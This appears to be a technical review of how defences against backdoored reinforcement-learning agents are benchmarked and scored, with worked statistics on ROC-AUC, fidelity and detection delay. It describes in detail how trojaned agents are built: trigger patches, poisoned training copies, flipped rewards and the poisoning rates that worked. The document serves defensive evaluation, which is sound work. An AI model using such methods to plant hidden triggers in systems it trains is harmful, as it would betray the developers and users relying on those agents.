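# Benchmarks for backdoor defences in reinforcement learning

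## Trojaned agents and the defences that need testing

A trojaned agent is a decision-making program that does its task normally until a particular signal, called the trigger, appears, and then does something an attacker chose. The hidden link from trigger to behaviour is the backdoor. These agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means they get better at a task by trying actions and collecting rewards. Training one takes a lot of data and tuning, so developers increasingly start from a ready-made agent from a vendor or a public repository (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026, *Plan2Cleanse*). Whoever trained that agent could have planted a backdoor in it, and researchers have built a range of defences. A benchmark for those defences is a collection of agents, some trojaned and some clean (with no planted backdoor), plus rules for scoring what each defence does with them.

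### Reinforcement learning

In the Atari game Breakout, a paddle keeps a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. The agent is the program that moves the paddle. At each time step it receives an observation (the screen), picks an action (such as moving left) and gets a reward (the points it has just scored). One full game is an episode. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on observations, and usually gives a probability for each action. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to increase the total reward. Many training methods also build a value network, which estimates how much more reward the agent will collect from a given point. The agent can play without the value network, but some defences need it.

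The usual formal model of such a task is a Markov decision process, written (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of environment states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for doing so. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point received 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point now. The goal of training is to find the policy π that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), the discounted sum of rewards over the episode.

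Often the agent cannot see the whole state. In one of the grid worlds in *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025), the agent has to cross a room but sees only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it. The partially observed version of the model adds two items to cover this, giving (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ). Ω is the set of possible observations, and O gives the probability of each one, given the state the agent has just reached and the action that took it there. This matters for backdoors because an attacker can change what the agent observes without changing the state.

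### A grey square in the corner of the screen

The simplest example comes from Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, who published *TrojDRL* in 2020. They trained agents on five Atari games. On a small share of the training frames they pasted a grey square, 3 pixels by 3, into the top left corner of the screen, where nothing in the game happens, and rewrote the reward so that training favoured the behaviour they wanted. If s is the true screen, the agent receives

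s̃ = (1 − m) ∘ s + m ∘ Δ

where ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel, the mask m is 1 on the nine pixels of the square and 0 everywhere else, and Δ holds the grey. The game itself carries on from s.

Kiourti and colleagues wanted an agent that scored about as well as a normal one when the square was absent, but badly when it was present. They also required the square to have little effect on a normally trained agent. Otherwise the failure might come from a weakness shared by all agents for that game rather than from the backdoor.

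In the targeted attack, the square makes the agent take one particular action. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025 per cent, was enough in all five games, and the trojaned agents took the chosen action 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the square was present. In the untargeted attack, the square makes the agent act more or less at random, and this required 80,000 to 320,000 poisoned frames. With the square on the screen, a normally trained Breakout agent lasted 822 frames on average before losing a life, while the trojaned agents lasted between 24 and 32, depending on the attack.

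Kiourti and colleagues then tried Neural Cleanse, a defence from image classification. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to any image the patch is pasted onto. If one label needs only a tiny patch and the others need large ones, that label is probably the attacker's target and the patch is probably the trigger. An agent that chooses from a few actions based on a screen image is similar enough to a classifier that the same search can run on it, with actions in place of labels.

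Neural Cleanse produced a pattern for a targeted Breakout agent that was close enough to the grey square for a person to recognise. For an untargeted agent, it produced four different patterns, one per action, and Kiourti and colleagues could not identify the trigger from them. The method relies on the trigger always leading to the same output, which an untargeted trigger does not do.

This result is narrower than later accounts of it. Ashcraft and colleagues, for example, write that Neural Cleanse fails on TrojDRL's agents, without limiting that to the untargeted ones. More recently, in *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) adapted Neural Cleanse to tell triggered time steps from ordinary ones and tested it on targeted agents for Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Its ROC-AUC (here, the chance that it scores a random triggered step above a random ordinary one) was 0.69, 0.74 and 0.70, respectively.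 These scores are better than guessing, which would give 0.5, but too low to rely on.

Guo and Huang also built agents whose backdoor is a plain if-statement, outside the trained weights, that switches to a separate, failing policy when the trigger appears. A version of Neural Cleanse scored exactly 0.5 on these agents. Guo and Huang explain that the learned policy contains no backdoor for the search to find. However, they had also moved to a black-box version of the method, which has less access to the agent, so it is hard to say how much of the drop each change caused.

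### How an agent differs from a classifier

A defender who has a classifier's fixed set of labelled training examples can search it for poisoned ones, but an agent's training data are generated as it acts in an environment. An attacker plants a backdoor by changing that environment, and Ashcraft and colleagues found that the only change that seemed unavoidable was to the reward function. Even a full record of training may not help a defender find the poisoned data. Kiourti and colleagues tried to separate poisoned inputs using activation clustering, which groups training inputs by the activity they cause inside the network, but the poisoned inputs made up only 0.025 per cent of the data, too few to form their own group.

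Clean test data are also harder to obtain for agents than for classifiers. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *SHINE* that anyone can set aside some clean images to check a classifier, but checking a self-driving agent the same way requires a simulator of roads and traffic, which people who just want to use the agent usually can't build.

Another difference is that a trojaned agent takes time to do damage, whereas a classifier that mislabels a stop sign fails immediately. In Breakout, about 20 frames pass between one paddle hit and the next, and Kiourti and colleagues note that their trojaned agents survived for roughly that long. A wrong move while the ball is on its way up does no harm if the paddle gets back in time. The attacker therefore has to keep the agent misbehaving until it does damage, and a defence has that long to detect the attack.

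What counts as damage also depends on the game. In Crazy Climber, the targeted agent lasted 423 frames with the square present, against 664 for a normal agent, but both figures varied so much between runs that the gap means little. The scores differed more clearly, as the trojaned agent added nothing in that time while the normal one added 13,870 points. A test that only counted lost lives could easily have missed this backdoor. Reward can also be misleading, because some newer attacks leave it looking normal while the backdoor is active, according to *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026). A trigger can also be a series of moves by an opponent rather than a patch in one frame, and then no single observation contains the whole trigger.

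### Four jobs a defence can do

Papers in this field use "defence" for programs that do quite different things. Some test whether an agent is trojaned, some recover the trigger, some detect or block the backdoor while the agent is running, and some repair the agent. Many do more than one of these, and they differ widely in how much access to the agent and its environment the defender needs.

**Detecting trojaned agents.** *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that the attacker rewarded the agent for misbehaving, so its value network should have learned to predict high reward when the trigger is present. BIRD searches for a small, dense change to the observation that maximises the predicted reward, then adds that change to every observation and measures the reward the agent actually gets. This reward should collapse if the agent is trojaned and hold steady or even improve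 if it is clean. BIRD flags the agent if the reward drops by at least 90 per cent of the largest reward difference possible in that environment. The method needs the policy network, the value network and a clean environment to run the agent in. The 90 per cent threshold is meant for agents that were close to optimal before the change was added, and Chen, Guo and colleagues advise a different setting for weaker agents.

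Other detectors need different inputs. Chen, Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 detector by Acharya and colleagues that needs the agent's weights and a set of other agents, already labelled as trojaned or clean, to train a classifier.

**Recovering the trigger.** BIRD's search also produces a candidate trigger. In two-player games, a triggered agent's accumulated reward drops noticeably after several time steps, so *PolicyCleanse* (Guo et al., 2023) trains an opponent to find moves that cause such a drop. Plan2Cleanse looks for triggers in a similar way with Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead method used in game-playing programs, and replays each candidate to confirm that it works. It works without access to the agent's weights but needs a simulator in which to try thousands of sequences.

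SHINE starts with episodes in which the agent did badly. It identifies the time steps that best explain the poor result, then looks for the smallest part of the observation that still produces the same action at those steps, and treats that part as the trigger. Yuan and colleagues designed it for defenders who have no clean environment and can only watch the agent in one the attacker can also reach. SHINE can only find a trigger that appeared in some of the episodes it analyses.

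**Noticing or blocking activation at run time.** Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, clean the agent's input without changing the agent. They collect observations from a trigger-free environment, work out the directions in which those observations vary, and project every new observation onto the space those directions span. If a corner never changes in the clean observations, a grey square placed there lies outside that space, so the projection removes it. The defender needs some clean episodes but no access to the agent's internals. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the idea to control software for mobile networks. It explicitly makes the same assumption, that the defender can run the agent in a controlled test cell but cannot inspect or retrain it.

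The projection defence's weak point is its assumption that the trigger lies outside the clean space. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas and colleagues (2024) gave a Breakout agent a trigger made of things that can occur in the normal game. The projection did not remove the trigger, and the agent still responded to it. They monitor the network's internal activity instead, which requires access to the weights.

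PolicyGuard and BehaviorGuard monitor what the agent does. In PolicyGuard, Guo and Huang fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, to 20,000 episodes from a clean environment. They then flag time steps at which the model is unusually uncertain about the agent's behaviour. Because the model needs whole episodes as input, at each step they complete the game so far with the endings of recorded clean episodes. In BehaviorGuard, Yu and colleagues compare the agent's action probabilities with their averages over clean runs. If the probabilities drift from those averages for several steps, BehaviorGuard usually overrides the agent with the most common action at that point in the clean runs. This seems a crude substitute in any game that does not unfold the same way each time. BehaviorGuard also needs the probability of every action, which a query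 interface to the agent may not provide.

Chen, Guo and colleagues tried to repair a trojaned agent by pasting the recovered trigger into the environment and retraining the agent under the true reward. The agent learned to ignore the recovered trigger but often stayed vulnerable to the real one, which was slightly different. It also tended to get worse at its ordinary task. Their fix resets some of the neurons and adds a penalty for losing normal performance. Any repair of this kind requires access to the agent's weights and enough computing power to fine-tune them.

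| Defence | Jobs | What the defender must have |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Detect, recover trigger, repair | Weights, value network, clean environment |
| PolicyCleanse | Detect, recover trigger, repair | An environment to play against the agent; weights |
| SHINE | Recover trigger, repair | Weights; episodes in which the trigger appeared |
| Plan2Cleanse | Detect, recover trigger, block | Simulator |
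| Bharti and colleagues | Block | Observations from clean episodes |
| PolicyGuard | Notice | Clean environment; the agent's observations and actions |
| BehaviorGuard | Detect, notice, block | Action probabilities; statistics from clean runs |

Chen, Chin and colleagues publish a similar comparison of nine defences, with columns for weights and clean data but none for a simulator, which their own method requires. They argue that simulators are becoming a normal part of safety testing in robotics and communications. Yuan and colleagues, using their self-driving example, think a trustworthy simulator is often unavailable. Both can be right, since an Atari emulator is free but a faithful simulation of a city's traffic is not. Two detectors with the same score may therefore have had very different access to weights, clean data and simulators.

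### Why evaluators plant the backdoor themselves

Suppose a company runs a detector on 1,000 agents from a public repository and the detector clears 990 of them. Nobody can tell how many of the 990 are trojaned, because the agents are not labelled as clean or trojaned and a well-made backdoor does not change an agent's scores on ordinary tests.

The ten alarms are easier to follow up, but they are less conclusive than they seem. Plan2Cleanse counts any sequence of moves that reliably lowers the agent's reward as a trigger, and clean agents can have weaknesses like that too. Ashcraft and colleagues cite work in which one agent's actions were enough to make another play badly, with no backdoor involved. Single actions are also hard to judge. Kiourti and colleagues found it hard to see anything wrong in the actions of an untargeted Crazy Climber agent with the square on the screen unless they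 already knew how it acted without the square.

Repairs are also hard to check without knowing the real trigger. Chen, Guo and colleagues found that the real trigger still worked after simple retraining, but they could discover this only because they knew what it was. With a downloaded agent, they would have tested the recovered trigger, seen it fail, and concluded that the agent was fixed.

Evaluators train their own trojaned agents. They choose the trigger and the behaviour, check that the trigger produces the behaviour, and train clean agents on the same task for comparison. Then they give the defence all the agents, without labels marking which are trojaned.

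## What a known trigger lets an evaluator measure

An evaluator who has planted a trigger knows which agents are trojaned, at which time steps the trigger was present, and what the trigger looks like. Each fact is a label, or correct answer, for scoring a defence, and each suits different tasks.

| Label | Defence job | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: trojaned or clean | Detecting trojaned agents | ROC-AUC; share caught at a fixed false-alarm rate |
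| Episode or step: trigger present or absent | Noticing or blocking activation | False alarms, delay, return under attack |
| Episode: trigger present or absent, before and after a repair | Repairing the agent | Fidelity |
| Trigger: its pattern, place or sequence | Recovering the trigger | Effect on trojaned and clean agents; overlap with the planted trigger |

Some defences, such as SHINE by Yuan and colleagues, both pick out time steps and recover a trigger. An evaluator can compare the time steps with the step labels and the recovered trigger with the planted one.

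A clean agent may still have other weaknesses, and an agent should be labelled trojaned only if its trigger works. Evaluators usually check that the trigger works by measuring the attack success rate, the share of triggered episodes or steps in which the agent shows the planted behaviour.

Steps are harder to label when the trigger is a sequence. Yu and colleagues tested one in which a patch appears in each corner of the screen in turn over four steps, after which the agent misbehaves. It isn't obvious whether an alarm on the second step is a false alarm, and there is no patch on the screen during the misbehaviour. The simplest solution is to keep two records, one of the steps that contain any part of the trigger and one of the steps at which the planted behaviour is active. For the if-statement backdoors that Guo and Huang built, the second record is exact, because the evaluator can log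 when the code switches policies. For a trained backdoor, the evaluator must infer it from the agent's actions. Replaying the episode from the same random seed without the trigger helps show where the actions start to differ.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each agent a suspicion score. The ROC-AUC is the fraction of all possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean agent in which the trojaned agent scores higher, with ties counting half. With 24 agents of each kind there are 576 pairs, and a detector that orders 547 of them correctly has an ROC-AUC of 0.95.

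ROC-AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of trojaned agents caught against the share of clean agents wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold moves from strict to lax. Hanley and McNeil (1982), writing about medical diagnosis, explained that this area is also the probability of ranking a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one.

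TrojAI, a US government research programme that ran competitions in detecting trojaned models, started with a different measure. Its detectors had to give each model a probability p of being trojaned, and the main score was the cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here N is the number of models, and yᵢ is 1 if model i is trojaned and 0 if it is clean. A lower score is better, and a detector that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.69. For a clean model, an output of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, 0.999 adds 6.9, and exactly 1 makes the whole score infinite.

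The early TrojAI detectors were reasonably accurate if any output of 0.5 or more counted as "trojaned". But their probabilities were badly calibrated, so a model scored at 0.9 did not have a 90 per cent chance of being trojaned. Cross-entropy penalised this heavily, and teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. They also learned to clip them to keep them from getting too close to 0 or 1.

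Clipping a detector's probabilities can greatly change its cross-entropy. Suppose a detector is right about 47 of 48 models, with 99 per cent confidence each time, but gives the last one, which is trojaned, a 10⁻¹⁵ probability of being trojaned. Its cross-entropy is 0.73, worse than if it had answered 0.5 every time. Raising every answer below 0.001 to 0.001 lowers the cross-entropy to 0.15. This doesn't change the order of the 48 models, so the ROC-AUC stays at 0.96.

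TrojAI eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure for this reason. This made sense for a competition between detection methods, where calibration was mostly a distraction. But someone deciding whether to use a particular agent needs a yes or a no, and ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold the detector's makers set for that decision. A detector can also raise its ROC-AUC by ranking agents well at false-alarm rates that no user would accept.

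Suppose 10 of the 1,000 agents in a repository are trojaned, and a detector catches nine of them. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean agents, it raises about 10 false alarms, which is manageable, but at 5 per cent it raises about 50. A benchmark should therefore also report the share of trojaned agents caught at a low, fixed false-alarm rate. Yu and colleagues report a similar measure for episodes. When they removed one component of their detector in a two-player game, the area under the curve fell from 0.98 to 0.84, but the share of triggered episodes caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell from 92 to 52 per cent.

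Measuring a 1 per cent false-alarm rate takes hundreds of clean agents, because with 24, a single false alarm gives a rate of about 4 per cent.

### How precise a score from 48 agents is

Training agents is expensive, so benchmarks tend to be small and their scores depend heavily on which agents happen to be in them. Hanley and McNeil provide a quick estimate of the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation. For an ROC-AUC of A, measured on n₁ trojaned and n₀ clean agents, it is

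SE = √{ [ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₁n₀) }

Q₁ is the chance that two random trojaned agents both score above one random clean agent, and is approximately A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one random trojaned agent scores above two random clean ones, and is approximately 2A²/(1 + A).

With A = 0.95 and 24 agents of each kind, Q₁ is 0.9048, Q₂ is 0.9256 and A² is 0.9025. The three terms in the square brackets come to 0.048, 0.052 and 0.532, or 0.632 in total. Dividing by 576 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.033.

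The usual 95 per cent interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 0.885 to 1.015. An ROC-AUC can't exceed 1, so a symmetrical interval fits poorly this close to the maximum. Resampling the agents many times and recomputing the score each time avoids this problem. With either method, a score of 0.95 on this benchmark is compatible with a true value below 0.9.

At this size, a single agent can change the score substantially. If a detector ranks 23 trojaned agents above every clean one and the last below all of them, it gets 24 pairs wrong and its ROC-AUC is 0.958. Quadrupling the benchmark to 96 agents of each kind roughly halves the standard error, to 0.016. The formula also assumes the agents are independent. If the 24 trojaned agents share four triggers, a detector that fails on one trigger may miss six agents at once, and the real uncertainty is larger than 0.033.

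Comparing two detectors needs another step. Suppose a second detector scores 0.90 on the same 48 agents, with a standard error of 0.047. Treating the two scores as independent gives the difference of 0.05 a standard error of 0.057, so it could easily be chance. But the scores are not independent, because an agent that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) gives a correction for this, which uses the correlation r between the two areas:

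SE(A₁ − A₂) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂ )

If r were 0.8, the standard error of the difference would fall from 0.057 to 0.028 with no extra training, which is why detectors scored on the same agents need a paired test. The difference in this example would still be only 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual cut-off of 1.96. To allow paired tests, a benchmark has to keep each detector's score for every agent as well as the summary.

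### Scoring a repair

A repair should remove the backdoor without making the agent worse at its task. TrojAI combined the two aims in a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before × accuracy_after / accuracy_before

TrojAI scores a repair by multiplying the share of the attack success rate (ASR) that it removed by the share of normal performance that it kept. For language models, TrojAI measured normal performance by the score on a general knowledge test instead of accuracy. The obvious equivalent for an agent is its benign return, the total reward it earns when no trigger is present.

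If a repair lowers an agent's attack success from 0.98 to 0.20 and its benign return from 31 to 28, it has removed 80 per cent of the attack success (0.78/0.98) and kept 90 per cent of the return (28/31). The fidelity is the product of these two fractions, 0.72.

An agent that lost its backdoor completely but also lost 28 per cent of its return would also score 0.72. Most users would probably care which agent they had, so a benchmark should report both factors alongside their product. Clean agents need separate treatment, because their attack success starts near zero and the first factor is meaningless. Defenders will sometimes repair agents that were never trojaned, so a benchmark should also measure the return those agents lose. TrojAI's leaderboard tracked the accuracy of repaired clean models separately.

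Ratios of returns are harder to interpret than ratios of accuracies because returns can be negative in many games. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the return is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. Yu and colleagues report that a trojaned Pong agent scored 16.9 in normal play before simple retraining and 7.1 afterwards. The plain ratio, 7.1/16.9, suggests the agent kept 42 per cent of its performance. Measured from the lowest possible score, its performance fell from 37.9 to 28.1, so it kept 74 per cent. If the retraining had removed 80 per cent of the attack success, the fidelity would be 0.34 by the first calculation and 0.59 by the second.

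The plain ratio can also reverse the meaning of the score. A weak agent that goes from −10 to −15 has got worse, but −15/−10 is 1.5, so its fidelity goes up. The second factor should therefore be

(R_after − R_floor) / (R_before − R_floor)

where R is the benign return. The floor depends on how the evaluator sets up the game as well as on the game itself. Chen, Chin and colleagues ended each Pong episode after the first point, which makes the floor −1. Some environments have no lowest return, and there the average return of an agent that acts at random is a reasonable substitute. Whichever it is, the evaluator should fix it before seeing any repaired agents.

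### What counts as finding the trigger

A recovery method outputs a candidate trigger. The evaluator can judge the result strictly, by checking whether the candidate is the trigger they planted, or more loosely, by counting any input that makes the agent fail as a success.

PolicyCleanse uses the looser test, which does not involve the planted trigger. Guo and colleagues run its search from 500 random environment seeds and report the trigger detection success rate, the share of seeds on which the search finds a trigger. The trained opponent makes its moves and then stands still for 50 steps, while the researchers add up the agent's reward. For humanoid agents, a sequence of moves counts as a trigger if the agent falls over. For the four-legged "ant" agents, it counts if the lost reward is an extreme outlier compared with 500 runs against an inactive opponent.

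An agent counts as trojaned if even one seed produces a trigger. The search can therefore identify every trojaned agent even if few seeds succeed, but each additional seed adds another chance of a false alarm. If a clean agent had a 0.2 per cent chance of yielding a "trigger" on each seed, 500 independent seeds would flag it 63 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues found no triggers in their clean agents, but a benchmark has to run the search on clean agents with the same number of seeds to measure how often it raises false alarms.

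The looser test can also be too easy to pass. Chen, Chin and colleagues compared PolicyCleanse with a search that tries random moves. On the ant agents, random moves produced an accepted trigger on 59 per cent of seeds and PolicyCleanse on 60 per cent. On the humanoids, the figures were 3 and 61 per cent. They think that ants have so few ways of moving that random play often sets off the backdoor by accident. That is plausible, since their own, stronger search found nothing in clean agents. A 60 per cent success rate on ants is therefore almost no evidence that a search method works. Every benchmark that scores recovery should include random search as a baseline.

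Guo and colleagues found something similar in a sumo game, where an untrained opponent's moves could set off the trojaned agent. They suggest that the agent had overfitted to its opponent's normal moves, so anything unusual might make it fall.

The stricter test needs a measure of similarity. For a patch, one option is to divide the number of pixels that the recovered and planted patches share by the number that at least one of them covers. When the trigger is small, a slight error in position lowers this score sharply. If a method recovers a 4-by-4 patch one pixel too low and one pixel too far right, the score is 9/23, or 0.39, even though the agent may well respond to the recovered patch.

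Chen, Chin and colleagues only try to locate the trigger on the screen. They divide an Atari frame into 49 cells of 12 by 12 pixels and paint over one cell at a time. If exactly one cell changes the agent's action, the frame counts as a vote for that cell. In 1,000 frames, about a tenth of which contained the trigger, the correct cell got 14 of 15 votes when the trigger was a square patch and 44 of 62 when it was shaped like an equals sign.

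They then did the same with a clean agent and the patch pasted in, and the top cell got 9 of 18 votes. They dismiss this partly because nine votes is under 1 per cent of the 1,000 frames, but the square patch's 14 votes are only 1.4 per cent by the same measure. The top cell's share of the votes separates the two agents better, at 93 per cent against 50, though both shares are based on very few votes. An evaluator who knows the patch's location can avoid this kind of argument by setting the pass mark in advance.

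When the trigger is a sequence of moves, the evaluator can measure the distance between the recovered and planted sequences. On the humanoids, Chen, Chin and colleagues found an average distance of 2.5 between their recovered triggers and the planted one, against 3.7 between the planted trigger and ordinary play. On the ants, the distances were 1.9 and 2.4. These results point towards their conclusion that the recovered triggers closely match the planted ones, but a recovered ant trigger is still about four-fifths as far from the planted one as ordinary play is. A harder comparison would be with the trigger of a different trojaned agent, to check that the search has found this agent's backdoor and not just a type of movement that disrupts ants in general.

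The right criterion for a candidate trigger depends on what the defender will do with it. To decide whether to reject an agent, the defender can use any input that reliably causes the planted behaviour in the trojaned agent without disrupting clean agents. An input that makes clean agents fail too exposes a weakness in the task or the training method, which is worth knowing but is not evidence of a backdoor. For repair, closeness to the planted trigger matters more, because an agent can learn to ignore the recovered trigger and still respond to the real one. A repair should therefore be judged by the planted trigger's attack success rate afterwards.

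### Scoring a defence while the agent runs

A run-time defence has to decide at every step whether something is wrong. Guo and Huang score these decisions by ROC-AUC, as others score agents, using 10,000 observation-action pairs split evenly between normal and backdoored play. An even split is fine for testing how well the defence ranks the pairs. In deployment, however, nearly every step is normal, so even a small false-alarm rate per step can produce many false alarms.

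Against the recent Q-Inception attack, PolicyGuard caught 75 per cent of triggered steps in Pong and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of ordinary ones. Guo and Huang cap episodes at 200 steps, so a full episode without a trigger would produce about 20 false alarms. If the trigger were present for 10 of the 200 steps, the user would see seven or eight correct alarms and 19 false ones. The number of false alarms per clean episode is more useful than the rate per step because it shows how often a defence would interrupt normal work.

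Defences can reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious steps in a row. Yu and colleagues set BehaviorGuard's threshold so that 5 per cent of clean steps exceed it, but BehaviorGuard acts only after five consecutive steps above it. If steps were independent, a run of five clean steps would trigger it about three times in ten million. But steps are not independent, because unusual situations in a game tend to last for a while, so the evaluator has to count the false interventions in clean play.

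Waiting also gives the attack more time. Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the trigger and the first alarm, and for BehaviorGuard it is normally at least four. SHINE needs the complete episode before it flags any step, as Guo and Huang point out, so it can explain an attack but not interrupt it. An average delay can look short because it leaves out the attacks the defence never noticed. The share of attacks that the defence flags before the agent does any damage accounts for both late detections and missed attacks. The defence might have 20 frames to raise an alarm in Breakout, but far fewer in a driving task.

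If the defence also blocks the backdoor, the evaluator can measure the return under attack with the defence switched on. Yu and colleagues turn this into a mitigation rate, which is the share of the lost return that the defence recovers:

(R_defended − R_attacked) / (R_normal − R_attacked)

The mitigation rate is the score a defence recovers divided by the score the attack removed. Adding a constant to every return does not change this ratio, so it works with negative scores, but it becomes unstable when the attack does little harm. A strong targeted attack lowered a Pong agent's score from 16.9 to 2.1, and BehaviorGuard raised it to 18.2, a mitigation rate of 1.09. An untargeted attack lowered the score only to 8.1, and BehaviorGuard raised it to 20.0, a rate of 1.35. The defended scores differ by less than two points, and much of the gap between the rates comes from the weaker attack.

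A defence could also get a perfect mitigation rate by replacing all of the agent's actions with its own. The evaluator should record how often the defence overrides the agent when no trigger is present, and the benign return while the defence is running.

An override must also arrive before the agent has to act, or it is useless even if correct. Plan2Cleanse simulates about 2,000 steps for each action it replaces in the humanoid game. In a simulated mobile network, Chen, Chin and colleagues measured 26 milliseconds per replacement and say this is well within the network's limit. The limit they cite ranges from 10 milliseconds to a second depending on the control loop, so Plan2Cleanse would be fast enough for most of that range but too slow for the quickest loops.

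## Controlled experiments in building trojaned agents

The scores in the previous section depend on having trojaned agents whose backdoors work and clean agents to compare them with. Ashcraft and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measured how hard such agents are to produce. They trained 1,366 clean agents and 1,791 backdoored agents in four environments and counted how many learned the intended behaviour. TrojAI used agents from three of these environments in its detection competitions.

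### Earlier experiments

Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) introduced the basic method in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*. They trained an agent on two versions of an environment, one normal and one trojaned. In the trojaned version, the trigger appeared at a random time step, and the reward followed the user's goal before that step and the attacker's goal afterwards. Each episode used one version chosen at random, with odds that depended on how well the agent was doing in each.

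*The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) introduced open-source tools for producing trojaned models in bulk. Its reinforcement learning example was Atari Boxing, in which boxers score points by landing punches. The agent received numbers from the game's memory, such as the clock, the scores and the boxers' positions, instead of the screen. The trigger added 100 to every number and wrapped the result around at 256, so that 200 became 44. When the trigger was present, the environment multiplied the reward by −1, which rewarded the agent for losing.

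Karra and colleagues wanted an agent that scored above 50 on average without the trigger and below −50 with it. The agent met both conditions after about 21.5 million frames, and over 100 further games it averaged 52.22 without the trigger and −62.69 with it. Because this was a single agent, the result shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

Adding 100 to every number creates inputs that Boxing never produces, so an attacker using this trigger on a deployed agent would have to alter the data between the game and the network. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, proposed triggers that avoid this problem. They defined an in-distribution trigger as a pattern within Ω, the set of observations the environment can produce. They called all other triggers simple, though the usual term now is out-of-distribution.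 An attacker can set off an in-distribution trigger from inside the environment, for instance by moving an object.

The main example was a grid world with a line of lava that had a gap in it, and a shorter row of three lava squares. The trigger was the row meeting the line to form a cross or a T, and the planted behaviour was to step into that pattern. The trained agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and stepped into the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

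Ashcraft and Karra also planted a backdoor in Pursuit, a game in which four agents try to surround a fifth. They took a trained agent and continued its training, rewarding it for being one step short of surrounding the target and penalising it for actually surrounding it. The trigger is in-distribution, since it occurs in every successful chase, but the agent would therefore misbehave in ordinary use and anyone who tested it would notice.

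### Poisoned copies and a changed reward

In the grid worlds, Ashcraft and colleagues trained a single network on ten parallel copies of the environment, eight clean and two poisoned. In the poisoned copies, the trigger appeared and the reward changed. The trigger was the only sign that a copy was poisoned, so the network could do well in both kinds of copy only if its behaviour depended on the trigger.

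Ashcraft and Karra describe training a trojaned agent as multitask learning, with the ordinary task and the planted behaviour as the two tasks. They found that using 10 to 20 per cent triggered data often worked. According to TrojAI's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), several ratios of triggered to ordinary data could work, but each backdoor tended to have its own best ratio.

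The grid-world agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. In a clean copy of LavaWorld, the simplest environment, the reward for reaching the goal at step t is

R = 1 − 0.9 t/T

where T is the maximum number of steps, 250 in these experiments. Reaching the goal in 25 steps earns 0.91, and everything else earns 0. In a poisoned copy, stepping into lava earns a reward that also shrinks with time, and the goal earns nothing.

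The formula that Ashcraft and colleagues print for the poisoned reward differs from the description in words. It replaces R with 1 − R wherever R is positive. The reward for reaching the goal would then be 0.9 t/T, so the agent would get more by arriving later, and lava would still give no reward. Rewards under that formula also stay below 0.9, while their trojaned LavaWorld agents averaged 0.94 to 0.95 in triggered episodes. The training must therefore have followed the description in words, which Reese and colleagues repeat, and anyone rebuilding the environment should do the same.

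Where feasible, TrojAI trained agents and other models from random starting weights instead of fine-tuning one existing model many times, as an attacker might. Reese and colleagues explain that fine-tuned copies end up with similar weights, and that a backdoor is much easier to detect when a copy can be compared with the original model. Training from scratch produces more varied agents, but each one has to learn the whole task as well as the backdoor.

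### The four environments

In **LavaWorld**, the agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and has to reach a green square in the bottom right. A line of lava with one gap crosses the grid, and both the line and the gap move between episodes. The agent can go forward, turn left or turn right. It sees the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it as three layers of whole numbers, which encode the type of each square, its colour and some information about the agent.

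The trigger multiplies all the numbers in the grid by a constant or adds a constant to them, so it is out-of-distribution. The planted behaviour is to step into any lava square. Ashcraft and colleagues used a convolutional network, which scans the grid for local patterns, and a fully connected network, which takes in all the numbers at once. Training took at most 5 million frames.

**Randomized LavaWorld.** Ten lava squares are placed at random on an 11-by-11 grid, always leaving a path to the goal. The main trigger is a cross of five lava squares, which is in-distribution because random placement could produce one by chance. The agent has to step into one of the cross's squares, and other lava does not count.

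Ashcraft and colleagues began training on an easier, clean 7-by-7 grid with five lava squares. They introduced the larger grid and the poisoned copies once the average reward reached 0.8. The results below come from 22 clean convolutional agents, 20 clean fully connected agents and 37 trojaned agents of both types.

They also tried an arrow made of three lava squares as a trigger. Teaching an agent to react only to arrows pointing in a particular direction was harder, because the agent's view turns with it and it has no compass.

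In Colorful Memory, the agent starts in a room containing a key or a ball, then goes down a corridor that ends in a T. There is a key at one end of the T and a ball at the other, and the agent has to go to the object that matches the one in the room. It can't see both places at once, so it has to remember the first object.

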